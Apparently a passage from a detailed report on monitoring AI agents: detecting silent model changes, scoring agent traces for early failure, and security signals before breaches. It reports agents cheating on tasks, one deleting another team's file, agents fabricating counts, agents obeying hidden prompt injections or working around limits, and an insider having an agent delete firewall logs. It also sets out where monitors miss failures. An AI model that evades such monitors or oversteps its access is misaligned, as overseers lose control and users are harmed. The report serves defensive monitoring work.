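Some suppliers return those probabilities on request, as logarithms. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method averages them over many requests and compares the old averages with the new using a two-sample test.

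They tried it on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The alterations ranged from a single step of extra training to the removal of all the weights.

| Method | AUROC | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the text of longer replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two methods is within the margin of error, but the difference in cost makes hourly checks practical. The researchers checked 189 live endpoints (the addresses at which suppliers serve particular models) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints and nine on the 14 run by the hosting company Fireworks. Almost all the suspected changes affected open models, which customers might expect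 to be the most stable.

No supplier confirmed any of these changes. Two declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly, and two did not answer. The researchers set a very high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they probably missed smaller changes. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned log probabilities.

The group's next method needs only the text of the reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the likeliest first word. If d is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two tokens and T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, then the first token's share of the replies that begin with either one is

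1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

With an exact tie, d is 0 and each token appears half the time. If a small change to the model moves d to 0.02, the first token's share at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 50.5%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 88%. A prompt with a clear favourite would not reveal this change, because at low temperature the favourite appears every time, before and after the change.

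To find border inputs, the tester sends many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get different replies. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial endpoints the researchers tried. In tests on altered models, the method was about as accurate as methods that use log probabilities, at one-thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that reads only text. The researchers also ran it on 131 live endpoints.

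Neither method shows whether a change matters. New graphics chips, a cheaper version of the model or a new hidden instruction could each set off an alarm, so an alarm is best used to trigger the larger set of refund tests that night. Both methods would also have missed all three Claude Code changes if they had queried the model directly, because the faults were in the harness.

### Ratios, bills and complaints

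The retailer already has the agent's own traces, which cover the harness as well as the model. For the refund agent, an equivalent of reads per edit could be how many times it consults the refund policy per decision. If that number halves overnight while the requests stay the same, someone should look at a sample of decisions. Recording the type of each request alongside the ratio would show whether the work had changed too, which is the main doubt about the Claude Code analysis.

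Cost and token counts can also reveal a hidden change. Claude Code's memory bug made the system reprocess text it would normally have stored, and Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too fast. A rise in cost per task could therefore have pointed to a fault that no quality test had found.

Total cost is a poor signal of a supplier's change because it also depends on how heavily the system is used. In benvanik's analysis, requests to the model rose 80-fold from February to March, and their estimated cost at list prices rose from $345 to $42,121. But the user had deliberately increased the number of simultaneous sessions from between one and three to as many as ten or more. The February figures also look incomplete, because they show 1,498 requests for 5,608 user prompts, and every prompt should need at least one request. Token use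 on the nightly test set is a better measure because the workload never changes.

User complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but they are hard to tell from background noise, and Anthropic lost weeks to that problem in both 2025 and 2026. Public collections show how noisy complaints are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted and nobody verified. It rates 41% of them as causing no real damage and 3% as severe. Without a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, such a collection can't show whether agents are getting worse.

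A deployer can count complaints per 1,000 cases and log which model, harness version and settings each case used. If complaints double only among cases on a new version, the cause is much easier to find. Anthropic says specific, reproducible examples from users made its fixes possible. When people don't bother to complain, a deployer can count interruptions instead. In benvanik's logs, users stopped the agent 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the good period and 5.9 times in the bad one.

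Catching an unannounced change early depends on somebody watching for it. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in an automated pipeline, a drop in quality may go unnoticed until three tasks later. Another said that the instruction to keep replies short was still in place after Anthropic announced its removal. Nobody has confirmed that claim, but it is a reason to keep testing after a supplier reports a fix.

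### A new model brings a new failure rate

The largest change a supplier can make is to replace the model. The supplier can do this overnight if customers use an alias that always points to the latest version. Abraham and Bucknall note that Google's documentation describes its automatically updated Gemini alias this way.

How often an agent cheats can depend heavily on the choice of model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8%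 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Models from one supplier also differ widely. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same month, cheated in 18.6%. These rates come from Gray Swan's own scenarios, and the refund agent's rate could be much lower or higher. Still, a deployer can't assume a replacement model will fail as often as the old one, even if it is newer or scores better on other tests.

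A model swap can also change the share of alarms that are real. Suppose a monitor has 75% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the agent fails in 0.8% of runs, the monitor raises about 56 alarms per 1,000 runs, and 11% of them are real. If a new model fails in 8% of runs, the monitor raises about 106 alarms, and 57% are real. Failures rise tenfold but alarms less than double, so a team that watches only the alarm count would badly underestimate the change. Recall and the false-alarm rate may also shift, because the new model may fail in new ways. The retailer should therefore run the new model on its test cases before the switch. Before relying on the monitor again, it should record a new baseline and check the monitor against known outcomes.

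## Can an agent's run be seen going wrong before it ends?

A new baseline shows how often an agent fails after a model swap, but to stop a particular customer's refund from going wrong, security teams need an alert while the agent is still working on the case. Several research groups have built monitors that score an agent's trace after every step, and on benchmarks the better ones flag most failing runs before they end. But researchers have rarely shown that these alerts come before the agent's first mistake, and a monitor fitted to one agent often fails on another.

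### Six signs in a trace

| Sign | How to measure it | Why it may come before a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions | Identical calls, or two calls in alternation | The agent is spending steps without changing its approach |
| Streaks of tool errors | Share of recent calls that return an error | The agent lacks information or access it needs |
| Little new information | New sources or facts per step | More of the same searching is unlikely to help |
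| Unusual length | Steps or tokens so far, compared with successful runs | The agent hasn't found the usual route |
| Departure from the goal | Similarity between the latest step and the original request | The agent may complete a task nobody asked for |
| Unmet task conditions | Required checks or changes still missing from the trace | The agent may declare the job done too soon |

*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these signs in a system of three agents, one that planned, one that searched and one that ran code. The system worked on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. In one failed run, while researching the indentation of an Audre Lorde poem, it ran the same search twice, then kept reopening the same two web pages. Every call succeeded, so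 a count of tool errors would not have revealed the problem.

None of the signs is conclusive. In another run, three attempts to execute code failed, but the system still produced a usable, well-supported answer. Across all 165 runs, the correlation with ending without a usable answer was 0.39 for the tool-error rate, 0.27 for total tokens and 0.18 for the number of tool calls, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) points out that length is also a signal that often shows up late in a run.

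Some monitors use the model's uncertainty about its own words instead, but the evidence conflicts. *TRACER* (2026) reports an uncertainty score that typically crossed its failure threshold within the first 3.3% to 12.5% of a run on two Gemini 2.5 models. *Last Step Matters* (2026) finds that uncertainty in the middle of a long run is a poor predictor of the outcome. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, so a run may succeed after a low point, and the scores of failed and successful runs separate clearly only near the end. A score that is high from the first few steps may reflect a hard task rather than a run going wrong.

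Results reported at a percentage of a run's length also need care, because nobody knows a live run's final length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a monitor from *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), which models an agent's behaviour as moves between a small number of states. The monitor's AUROC was 0.63 when it scored each run at 25% of its final length, but 0.57 when it scored runs at a fixed step with a similar amount to read. Much of its apparent skill therefore came from information about the run's length.

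### How PrefixGuard scores a run

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines many signs into one score. Its monitor learns from finished runs, and the only label it needs is whether each run succeeded.

The monitor first turns every step into a record with the same fields, such as the action, the tool, its arguments, the result and the status. A language model looks at a dozen sample steps and proposes where to find each field in a given system's traces. This is done once, and the monitor then runs without the language model. Software converts each record into weighted counts of its words and word pairs, and a small neural network sorts the record into one of 16 or 32 types of event that it learned in training.

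A recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of earlier steps, then estimates the chance that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps, called the horizon. Because of this memory, the same event can carry different risks at different points in the run. For example, a third lookup of the same order can raise the estimated risk more than the first.

The horizon, H, also determines the training labels. In a failed run of T steps, step t is labeled "about to fail" if T − t ≤ H. With a horizon of three, that covers the last four steps. All other steps are labeled safe, including early steps in failed runs that came after the agent had already made its mistake.

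The monitor raises an alarm when the score first reaches a threshold. Huang and colleagues used successful runs to set this threshold so that about 10% of them would trigger an alarm.

### More lead, fewer failures caught

Huang and colleagues used 62,227 runs from four benchmarks: WebArena (using websites), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (varied tasks with written guidance) and TerminalBench (working at a command line). They set aside about a tenth of the runs for the final test. Averaged over horizons, recall ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench.

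On average, 15% to 39% of a failed run's steps were still to come when PrefixGuard first raised an alarm, compared with 3% to 12% for four older methods designed for business processes and computer logs. These averages count a missed failure as zero.

| Benchmark | Recall, horizon of 3 steps | Lead, horizon of 3 steps | Recall, no limit | Lead, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51.4% | 3.5% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
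| τ²-Bench | 99.7% | 16.5% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench | 74.1% | 5.9% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench | 96.4% | 22.4% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

Failed runs in the τ²-Bench test set averaged about 20 steps, so a lead of 16.5% is roughly three steps and a lead of 55.3% is roughly 11 steps. The actual false-alarm rate on τ²-Bench was 11% to 13%, slightly above the target.

Longer horizons consistently gave earlier warnings, but they often reduced recall. On SkillsBench, recall fell from 74% with a horizon of three steps to 55% with a horizon of 32. A long horizon labels many normal-looking steps "about to fail", which makes it harder to find a threshold that separates failing runs from healthy ones. A deployer can use a short horizon if its software can hold an email within one step, but if a clerk has to step in, it would need a longer horizon and would miss more failures on most of these benchmarks.

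Recall alone can be misleading. One of the older methods, which looks for unusual counts of each type of activity, caught every failure on three of the four benchmarks with 7% to 10% false alarms, but its warnings came with only 4% to 8% of the run left. Perfect recall from such a simple method is surprising, and failed runs in these benchmarks may share a telltale feature near the end.

A language-model judge did much worse than PrefixGuard. Huang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 200 partial runs from each benchmark and asked for the chance that each run would fail within three more steps. The judge's average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was between 0.08 and 0.45, compared with 0.56 to 0.84 for PrefixGuard. Its 0.08 on SkillsBench was no better than guessing, which would score about 0.09. The task was hard for the judge because the answer depends on when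 a run is likely to end. PrefixGuard could learn that from thousands of earlier runs, but the judge was given no examples.

Judges can do better at recognising some failures that have already begun. In tests by Dubey, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all 21 cases where an agent had switched to another goal, but only 18% of cases where a tool had returned corrupted content.

The main weakness of the PrefixGuard results is that every task in the test set also appeared in training. The monitor may have partly learned which tasks usually fail, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured its performance on new tasks or agents. A simpler network that averaged the words of all the steps so far, ignoring their order, matched or beat PrefixGuard in 15 of 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon. Because words alone can identify a task, this result adds to the concern that PrefixGuard partly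 learned which tasks fail. Huang and colleagues also measure how early a warning comes from the end of the run, not from the agent's mistake.

### Conditions the task must meet

A clerk can't tell from a risk score what to fix, so Huang and colleagues also condense the monitor into a diagram of between 5 and 32 states on average, each with its own risk. A person can follow a run's path through the diagram. They compare two phone-support runs in which the customer couldn't send picture messages. Both agents topped up the customer's data. One then checked the network settings, moved the phone off 2G and restored the service. The other called a tool that didn't exist, repeated its earlier repairs and handed the case on with the phone still on 2G. The first alarm on that run came at step 13 of 20.

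Explicit rules can sharpen such a score. One rule required the agent to look something up between any two changes it made. Among runs in one state of the diagram, the estimated risk of failure within three steps was 10% if the agent had obeyed the rule and looked something up since its last change, and 31% if it had already broken the rule.

Huang and colleagues also wrote five rules for retail tasks after inspecting failed runs. One requires refunds to go to the original payment method or the customer's own gift card. Of 359 runs, 94 failed and 265 succeeded; 19 of the failures and 21 of the successes broke at least one rule. The rules are weak predictors of failure, since fewer than half of the 40 runs they flagged failed. But security leaders still have reason to investigate a successful run that breaks a refund rule. In five of the 21 successful runs that broke a rule, the software had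 never rejected any of the agent's actions, so only the rules revealed the problem.

A similar rule would have prevented the refund agent's original failure. If the harness blocks the closing email until the payment service returns "paid", the agent can't tell a customer that a pending refund has gone through. The rule needs no training data, but somebody has to think of the condition beforehand.

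### Learning from healthy runs alone

PrefixGuard needs thousands of past runs, including many failures. Dubey's monitors need only healthy ones. They record the text of each step, the model's uncertainty and details of the action, such as which tool the agent called and whether it returned an error. The main monitor predicts the next step from the previous ones and measures how far the real step departs from the prediction. It then keeps a running total of the surprise:

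S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the surprise at step t compared with healthy runs, and k is an allowance for normal variation. In an invented example, k is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when the running total reaches 3. One step with a surprise of 2 adds 1.5, and the total falls back to zero if the next steps are normal. Six steps in a row with a surprise of 1 add 0.5 each and set off the alarm. The running total lets the monitor catch a small but persistent change that no single step would reveal.

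Dubey tested this by planting faults in live runs with real tools. Across nine collections of runs, the monitor caught between 48% and 100% of loops and between 17% and 100% of tool-error streaks. It caught 66% to 86% of sudden changes of goal in four of the five collections that had them. But it caught at most 20% of the cases where a tool returned the wrong document, because an agent can work normally with a wrong document.

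These detections came after the fault began, and the running total needs time to build up. Dubey also tried the monitor on AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs from another project. It had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate. In that collection, 61% of failures end within three steps of their onset. When at least nine steps remained, the monitor caught 51%.

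Naturally occurring failures were much harder to detect. Dubey collected 30 runs at a high temperature without planting any faults. Eleven failed: seven stopped silently before finishing, three contained invented counts, and one mixed in unsupported material. The monitors caught one of the three fabrications. As a group, the failed runs scored lower than the healthy ones, with an AUROC of 0.31 to 0.42. Even with a baseline from runs at the same temperature, the monitors raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs.

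A five-line completion check, which tests whether the last step is empty or contains only a tool call, caught all seven silent stops with no false alarms. Because it relies on the last step, it detects the failure only after the run has stopped, but the retailer could still pass the case to a clerk before the customer complains. Seven cases is a small sample, and catching all of them is consistent at 95% confidence with a true recall as low as 65%.

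Other direct checks also did better than the monitors. One uses the tool results the agent received to recalculate any total it states. On the same set of runs, this check caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. On 120 later runs, the unchanged check caught 54% of failures. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised this to 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs.

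These checks need a finished answer, but the software can run them before anyone receives it. When a check failed, Dubey's system returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and told it which check had failed. Over 120 runs, the share of successful tasks rose from 52% to 73%. The checks flagged no correct runs, so none were spoiled. Retrying from the same point rescued 45% of the failed runs when the agent was told which check had failed, and 16% when it was not.

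### How much work comes after the first warning?

Li, Yan and colleagues measured lead time in tokens. Of their 165 runs, 67 did not produce a usable answer, and 56 of those showed at least one warning, such as a repeated action or a streak of tool errors. On average, 58% of the tokens in those 56 runs came after the first warning. The average was 54.5% for the easiest questions, 63.8% for the middle group and 46.8% for the hardest.

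This suggests there is often time to act, but a deployer could not save all the computation at stake. The published counts imply that 27 of the 98 usable runs also raised a warning. The warnings therefore had a recall of 84%, a false-alarm rate of 28% and a precision of 67%, and stopping every run at its first warning would have discarded more than a quarter of the usable answers. Usable answers were not necessarily correct. When Li, Yan and colleagues had a language model compare 30 of them with the reference answers, it marked 12 as correct. The system was also limited to eight planning steps, so half the tokens may have covered only a few steps.

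They then tried acting on the warnings in ten questions of medium difficulty. After a loop warning the system had to vary its search, and after a warning about missing evidence it had to open a source. Eight of the ten runs produced usable answers, and the share of tokens spent after the first warning fell from 63.8% to 30.4%.

The pilot provides little evidence, because only one of its two failed runs had raised a warning, so the 30.4% describes a single run. With the intervention, eight out of ten answers were usable, compared with 62% for all middle-difficulty questions without it, but ten such runs would produce eight or more usable answers about one time in five even if the intervention did nothing. A better test would randomly assign a few hundred warned runs to receive the intervention or not, and compare how many answers were correct in each group.

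### Auditors trained on past failures

Three other systems use a language model trained specifically to judge unfinished runs. They differ most in the labels they need.

| Monitor | What it reads | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| PrefixGuard | Recorded fields of each step | Outcome of each run |
| Dubey's monitors | Text, uncertainty and action details of each step | Healthy runs only |
| AgentForesight | Full text of the run so far | The step with the decisive error and the agent responsible |
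| TRACES | Features inside an auditing model, followed from step to step | Outcome of each run |
| Dream2Discern | Full text of the run so far | Outcome of each run |

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer "continue" or "alarm" after every step of an agent's run. An alarm identifies the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction could have rescued the run. The system is meant to flag this mistake as soon as it happens, not to predict it.

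Its labels are hard to obtain. Zhang and colleagues planted errors at known steps in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. For natural failures, language models proposed the decisive step and further model calls checked each proposal. The resulting collection is AFTraj-2K, on which Dubey's monitor did badly. On runs kept out of training, AgentForesight raised false alarms in 2.4% of healthy runs and identified the exact step in 59.5% of failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised false alarms in 43.2% of healthy ones. On Who&When, an outside collection, AgentForesight's step accuracy was 57.7%, against 38.1% for GPT-4.1. Who&When contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

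Labels from model judges may also point to the wrong step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from different points in their failed runs and measured how often they succeeded from each. The agent's chance of success did not drop at 66% of the steps that four leading models had labelled as the first mistake. An auditor trained on such labels could learn to recognise symptoms of a failure rather than its cause. Planted errors avoid this problem, although they may be easier to spot than natural ones.

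TRACES and Dream2Discern avoid step labels. *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes an open model to give each unfinished run a failure score. During training, the method repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights that increase its errors, then trains it to answer correctly despite them. The paper compares the three auditors on AFTraj-2K and on StepShield, a safety collection whose test runs come from incident types absent from training. The table shows the share of healthy runs each auditor would flag with its threshold set low enough to catch 95% of failures.

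| Auditor | AFTraj-2K | StepShield |
|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight (7 billion parameters) | 90% | 78% |
| TRACES (4 billion) | 61% | 60% |
| Dream2Discern (4 billion) | 39% | 42% |

AgentForesight was trained to give verdicts rather than graded scores, which may put it at a disadvantage here. Dream2Discern does best, but it flags about four in ten healthy runs. That would overwhelm most teams, so a deployer would have to accept lower recall to reduce false alarms. Dream2Discern's weight changes account for only part of its performance. Ordinary fine-tuning on run outcomes already works well on AFTraj-2K, where the weight changes raised AUROC from 0.950 to 0.953 for the smaller of two versions and from 0.937 to 0.962 for the larger.

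### What carries over to a company's own agents

Direct checks transfer best to other agents. Dubey ran the checks on totals and required calls, unchanged, on an agent built on a different family of models. They caught all 110 failures and raised no alarms on the ten healthy runs. A company still has to write the rules for its own tasks.

Learned baselines transfer badly. Dubey fitted a monitor to one model and used it on another with the same tasks and tools. It raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.53. The AUROC reached 0.89 when the monitor was refitted to the new model's healthy runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried the same published monitor on coding tasks, where its AUROC stayed between 0.44 and 0.55 for the first 30 steps. The healthy runs used to fit a monitor should therefore come from the deployer's own agent, with the same model, tools and temperature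 as in live use.

PrefixGuard and Dream2Discern would both need a company's own runs with known outcomes. The refund agent's deployer can get the outcomes from its payment ledger, but it may have to wait for enough runs, since PrefixGuard's smallest training set had 4,233. It can't get more runs by editing old traces and keeping their labels, because changing a step can change the outcome. When Dream2Discern changed one step in failed runs and let the agents continue, 86% of the new runs succeeded.

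None of this requires access to the agent's internals. TRACES and Dream2Discern need the internals of the auditing model, but the deployer can run an open model for this, even if the agent uses a rented closed model. Probes on the agent's activations would need its weights. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested such probes on two open coding models over the first ten turns of a run. When they compared only runs of the same task, the average AUROC was 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, so a deployer without the weights may lose little early in a run.

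Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied 17 models and found that failures were harder to predict in the stronger ones. Among runs of the same task, the AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, so strength may not be the cause, but the result is another reason to retest a monitor after upgrading the agent.

The retest should compare failed and successful runs of the same kind of request and include some kinds of request that the monitor never saw in training. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* makes the first comparison during training by pairing failed and successful attempts at the same coding task. Its monitor raises no flags during the first 20 steps. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, restarting flagged runs cut token use by 15% to 20%, with false alarms on 5% of successful runs.

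## Which security signals come before a breach or an agent's misuse of access?

An agent can do harm while its work looks normal, so monitors that score its runs for signs of work going badly can miss the harm. An intruder may be using the agent's login, or the agent may be following instructions hidden in a customer's email or have found a way around a limit that was slowing it down. Most signs of these problems are in data that security teams already keep, such as access settings, login records and network logs.

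Some of these signs are standing weaknesses, such as unneeded permissions. A CISO should fix them, but they don't show when misuse will happen. Others are events, such as a tool call blocked by access rules, and these can show when to investigate.

### Standing weaknesses

The lead times in this table and the next are estimates based on how each failure would unfold, not measurements.

| Weakness | Where to find it | What it may precede | Likely lead time | Innocent explanation |
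|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent missing from the company's register | Login and cloud records, compared with the register | Misuse that no owner is watching for | Weeks to years | A pilot that someone forgot to register |
| Permissions the agent never uses | Access settings, compared with traces | The agent reads or changes records outside its task | Months to years | A task that comes up once a year |
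| Old or shared keys | Key store and login records | An intruder acts under the agent's name | Months to years | An old system that can't renew keys automatically |
| Missing logs | The tools' own records, compared with traces | Misuse that nobody can see or reconstruct | Months, or none if someone has just deleted them | A storage fault or a new log format |
| Unreviewed tool connection | Harness settings and change records | A compromised tool feeds the agent instructions or takes its data | Days to months | An engineer's test |

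All five appear in some form in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the agency wrote with five others from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies recommend keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it. They also recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running, which can reveal agents that nobody registered.

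One of their hypothetical scenarios involves an agent much like the retailer's. A company connects a scheduling tool to its customer-support agent without a thorough review, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over the tool, uses the agent's old permissions to reach customer accounts, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The company could have found each of these weaknesses beforehand by checking its settings.

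Missing logs can be a weakness or a sign that misuse has already happened. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, so the agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs. The retailer can also check for missing logs by comparing the agent's traces with the payment service's independent count of refund requests. If the service received 212 requests from the agent on Monday and the traces contain only 205, the retailer needs to investigate the other seven.

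### Suspicious activity

| Activity | Where to find it | What it may precede | Likely lead time | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denied tool calls | Harness and tool logs | The same attempt succeeds by another route | Seconds to days | A bug, or a permission that someone has just tightened |
| Requests for wider access | Identity system's log | Misuse of the new access | Hours to weeks | A new duty that requires it |
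| New network destinations | Firewall and web-proxy logs | Data leaves the company | Seconds to hours | A supplier has moved its service |
| Unusual data volumes | Database and network logs | A larger theft | Minutes to hours, often none | A seasonal rush or a backlog |
| Use of a decoy credential | Login records for the decoy | An intruder enters real systems | Minutes to days | A security scan |
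| More detected prompt injections | Content filter's log | The agent obeys one | Seconds for one message, perhaps days for a campaign | A more sensitive filter, or harmless text that looks hostile |

A prompt injection is a hostile instruction hidden in content that the system reads, such as an email or a web page. A decoy credential is a login or key left where an intruder is likely to find it. No real task uses it, so an alarm set off by its use should rarely be false. The alarm comes after the break-in, but it may still come before the intruder reaches any customer data.

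Denied calls are harder to interpret because they depend on how tight the permissions are. If the refund agent's login can open every customer's file, the access rules will never deny it a file, however many it opens. A low number of denials can therefore mean the agent behaves well or has far too much access. The retailer should remove the permissions the agent doesn't need before treating denials as a signal.

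The logs also have to show who was acting, but many agents inherit a person's or a system's credentials, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Even if an agent has its own login, an intruder who steals its key and copies its usual pattern of work may not trigger an alarm on unusual behaviour.

Someone can also persuade an agent to do what they aren't allowed to do themselves. The agent's permissions cover the action, so its log looks normal. The retailer can detect this only if it records who made each request and compares the action with that person's permissions.

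### Three weak signs in one refund run

Suppose the refund agent handles 500 runs a day. In an ordinary month, the content filter flags a possible prompt injection in 1% of runs, the access rules block the agent from opening a record outside the open case in 2%, and the agent contacts an unfamiliar web address in 1%. All the figures in this example are invented. If each sign triggered its own alarm, there would be about 20 alarms a day, nearly all of them false.

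On Tuesday, all three signs occur in one run. The filter flags some text in a customer's email but lets it through. The agent then tries to open another customer's record, but the access rules block it. A minute later, the agent contacts a web address it has never used. If the signs are unrelated in healthy runs, they should occur together in 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.01 of them, or two in a million. This would happen about once every 1,000 days, so an analyst has time to read the trace whenever it does.

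The combination also improves precision. Suppose an attacker takes control of the agent in 10 of every million runs. If the filter flags eight of those and about 10,000 healthy runs, its precision is 0.08%. If three of the 10 show all three signs, along with two healthy runs, the combination's precision is 60%. But its recall is 30%, compared with 80% for the filter, so the retailer can't rely on the combination alone.

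This calculation also holds only if the signs have separate innocent causes. A newly connected delivery-tracking tool could produce all three at once by contacting its own web address, returning text that resembles instructions, and prompting the agent to attempt record lookups that the access rules block. If such causes made the signs coincide in 100 healthy runs per million, precision would drop to about 3%. The analyst would still have only one trace to read about every 19 days, and could start by checking whether anyone had recently connected a new tool.

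Datadog, which sells monitoring software, gives similar advice based on its own experience. It recommends reviewing suspected injections alongside sensitive tool results and the agent's later actions, because harmless text that resembles an injection can cause false alerts. Changes in cost or token use can add context.

### Do weaknesses predict breaches?

The idea that visible weaknesses come before breaches is older than AI agents. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) tried to forecast which organisations would suffer a security incident, using only what an outsider could measure about their networks.

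The researchers used five signs of poor management, such as the share of an organisation's website certificates that browsers don't trust. They also counted how many of its internet addresses appeared each day on public blacklists for sending spam, hosting phishing or scanning other networks. Adding the network's size and summary statistics gave 258 measures. They trained a classifier on the earlier incidents in a set of more than 1,000 reports from mid-2013 to the end of 2014, then tested it on the later ones. The measures came from the two months before the month of the incident in one version of the test, and could be up to a year old in another.

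At one setting, the classifier flagged 90% of the organisations that later had an incident and 10% of those that did not. This is good evidence that outsiders can see signs of elevated risk in advance, although the setting is one point on a curve of test results and was not fixed beforehand.

The classifier would still make a poor alarm. Liu and colleagues divided the internet into about 2.9 million networks by owner, and fewer than 1,000 of the owners were known victims. With 1,000 victims, the classifier would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag about 290,000 others, so only 0.3% of its flags would be correct. A flagged organisation would be about nine times as likely as average to have a reported incident, which is useful to an insurer setting prices but not enough for a CISO to conclude that an attack is coming. Liu and colleagues believe that many victims never reported their incidents.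 If there were actually 100,000 victims and the error rates stayed the same, about 24% of flags would be correct.

Victims and non-victims differed clearly in their untrusted certificates and in their open resolvers, which are servers that look up internet addresses for anyone who asks. They differed much less in the other three signs of poor management. Liu and colleagues point out that these faults suggest an organisation lacks the policies or tools to notice its own mistakes, but don't necessarily give an attacker a way in. An organisation that fixes only its certificates might therefore lower its predicted risk without becoming any safer.

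Some of the classifier's success may also come from differences in size and prominence between the organisations it compared. A large, well-known company attracts more attacks and more press coverage than a small one, and network size was among the 258 measures. Some labels were also imprecise. When attackers defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, the researchers had to label the whole network of the city's hosting company as the victim. *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents* (Liu, 2019), by one of the same researchers, later took up finer-grained prediction.

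These results don't transfer directly to agents. Liu and colleagues excluded deliberate misuse by insiders, the type of incident most like an agent exceeding its authority. They included website defacements and attacks that knock a service offline, which have little to do with an agent's permissions. To test whether the weaknesses in the first table predict breaches, researchers would have to record them at many companies before any incident, then compare breach rates at companies with and without each weakness.

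Surveys can show how common the weaknesses are, but not whether they lead to breaches. *CISA Drew the Red Lines on Agentic AI*, from the data-security vendor Kiteworks, reports a survey in which 63% of organisations could not enforce limits on what an agent may be used for, and 60% could not quickly stop a misbehaving agent. These figures are best read as respondents' opinions of their own controls, and Kiteworks sells products for such problems.

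### What the guidance recommends logging

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend the widest monitoring. They want organisations to record every agent's tool use in a form people can read, log changes to identities and privileges, and monitor agents' internal processes as well as their inputs and outputs. They acknowledge that such logs are large and often repetitive, which makes useful signals hard to extract.

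NIST's preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) proposes logging requests, responses and whether each response matched policy. It also proposes tracking an AI system's network traffic separately from other traffic, so that investigators can tell whether a person or an AI system started an event. It suggests watching for unexpected file writes and calls to other software. The draft gives logging a priority of 1, the highest, and separate tracking of AI traffic a 2.

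NIST is still reviewing comments on the draft, which it now calls the *Cyber SI Profile*. A September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to NIST's page for a related project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. That project is meant to produce detailed security controls, but the controls for agents are still proposals.

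The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of security specialists, publishes a list of the ten main risks for agents, including hijacked goals, misused tools and abused privileges. According to *What is the OWASP Top 10 Agentic AI*, a summary by the logging software vendor Graylog, OWASP's monitoring advice is to log what agents do, track their goals and tool use, and alert on deviations. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the list and gives a named real-world example for six of the ten risks.

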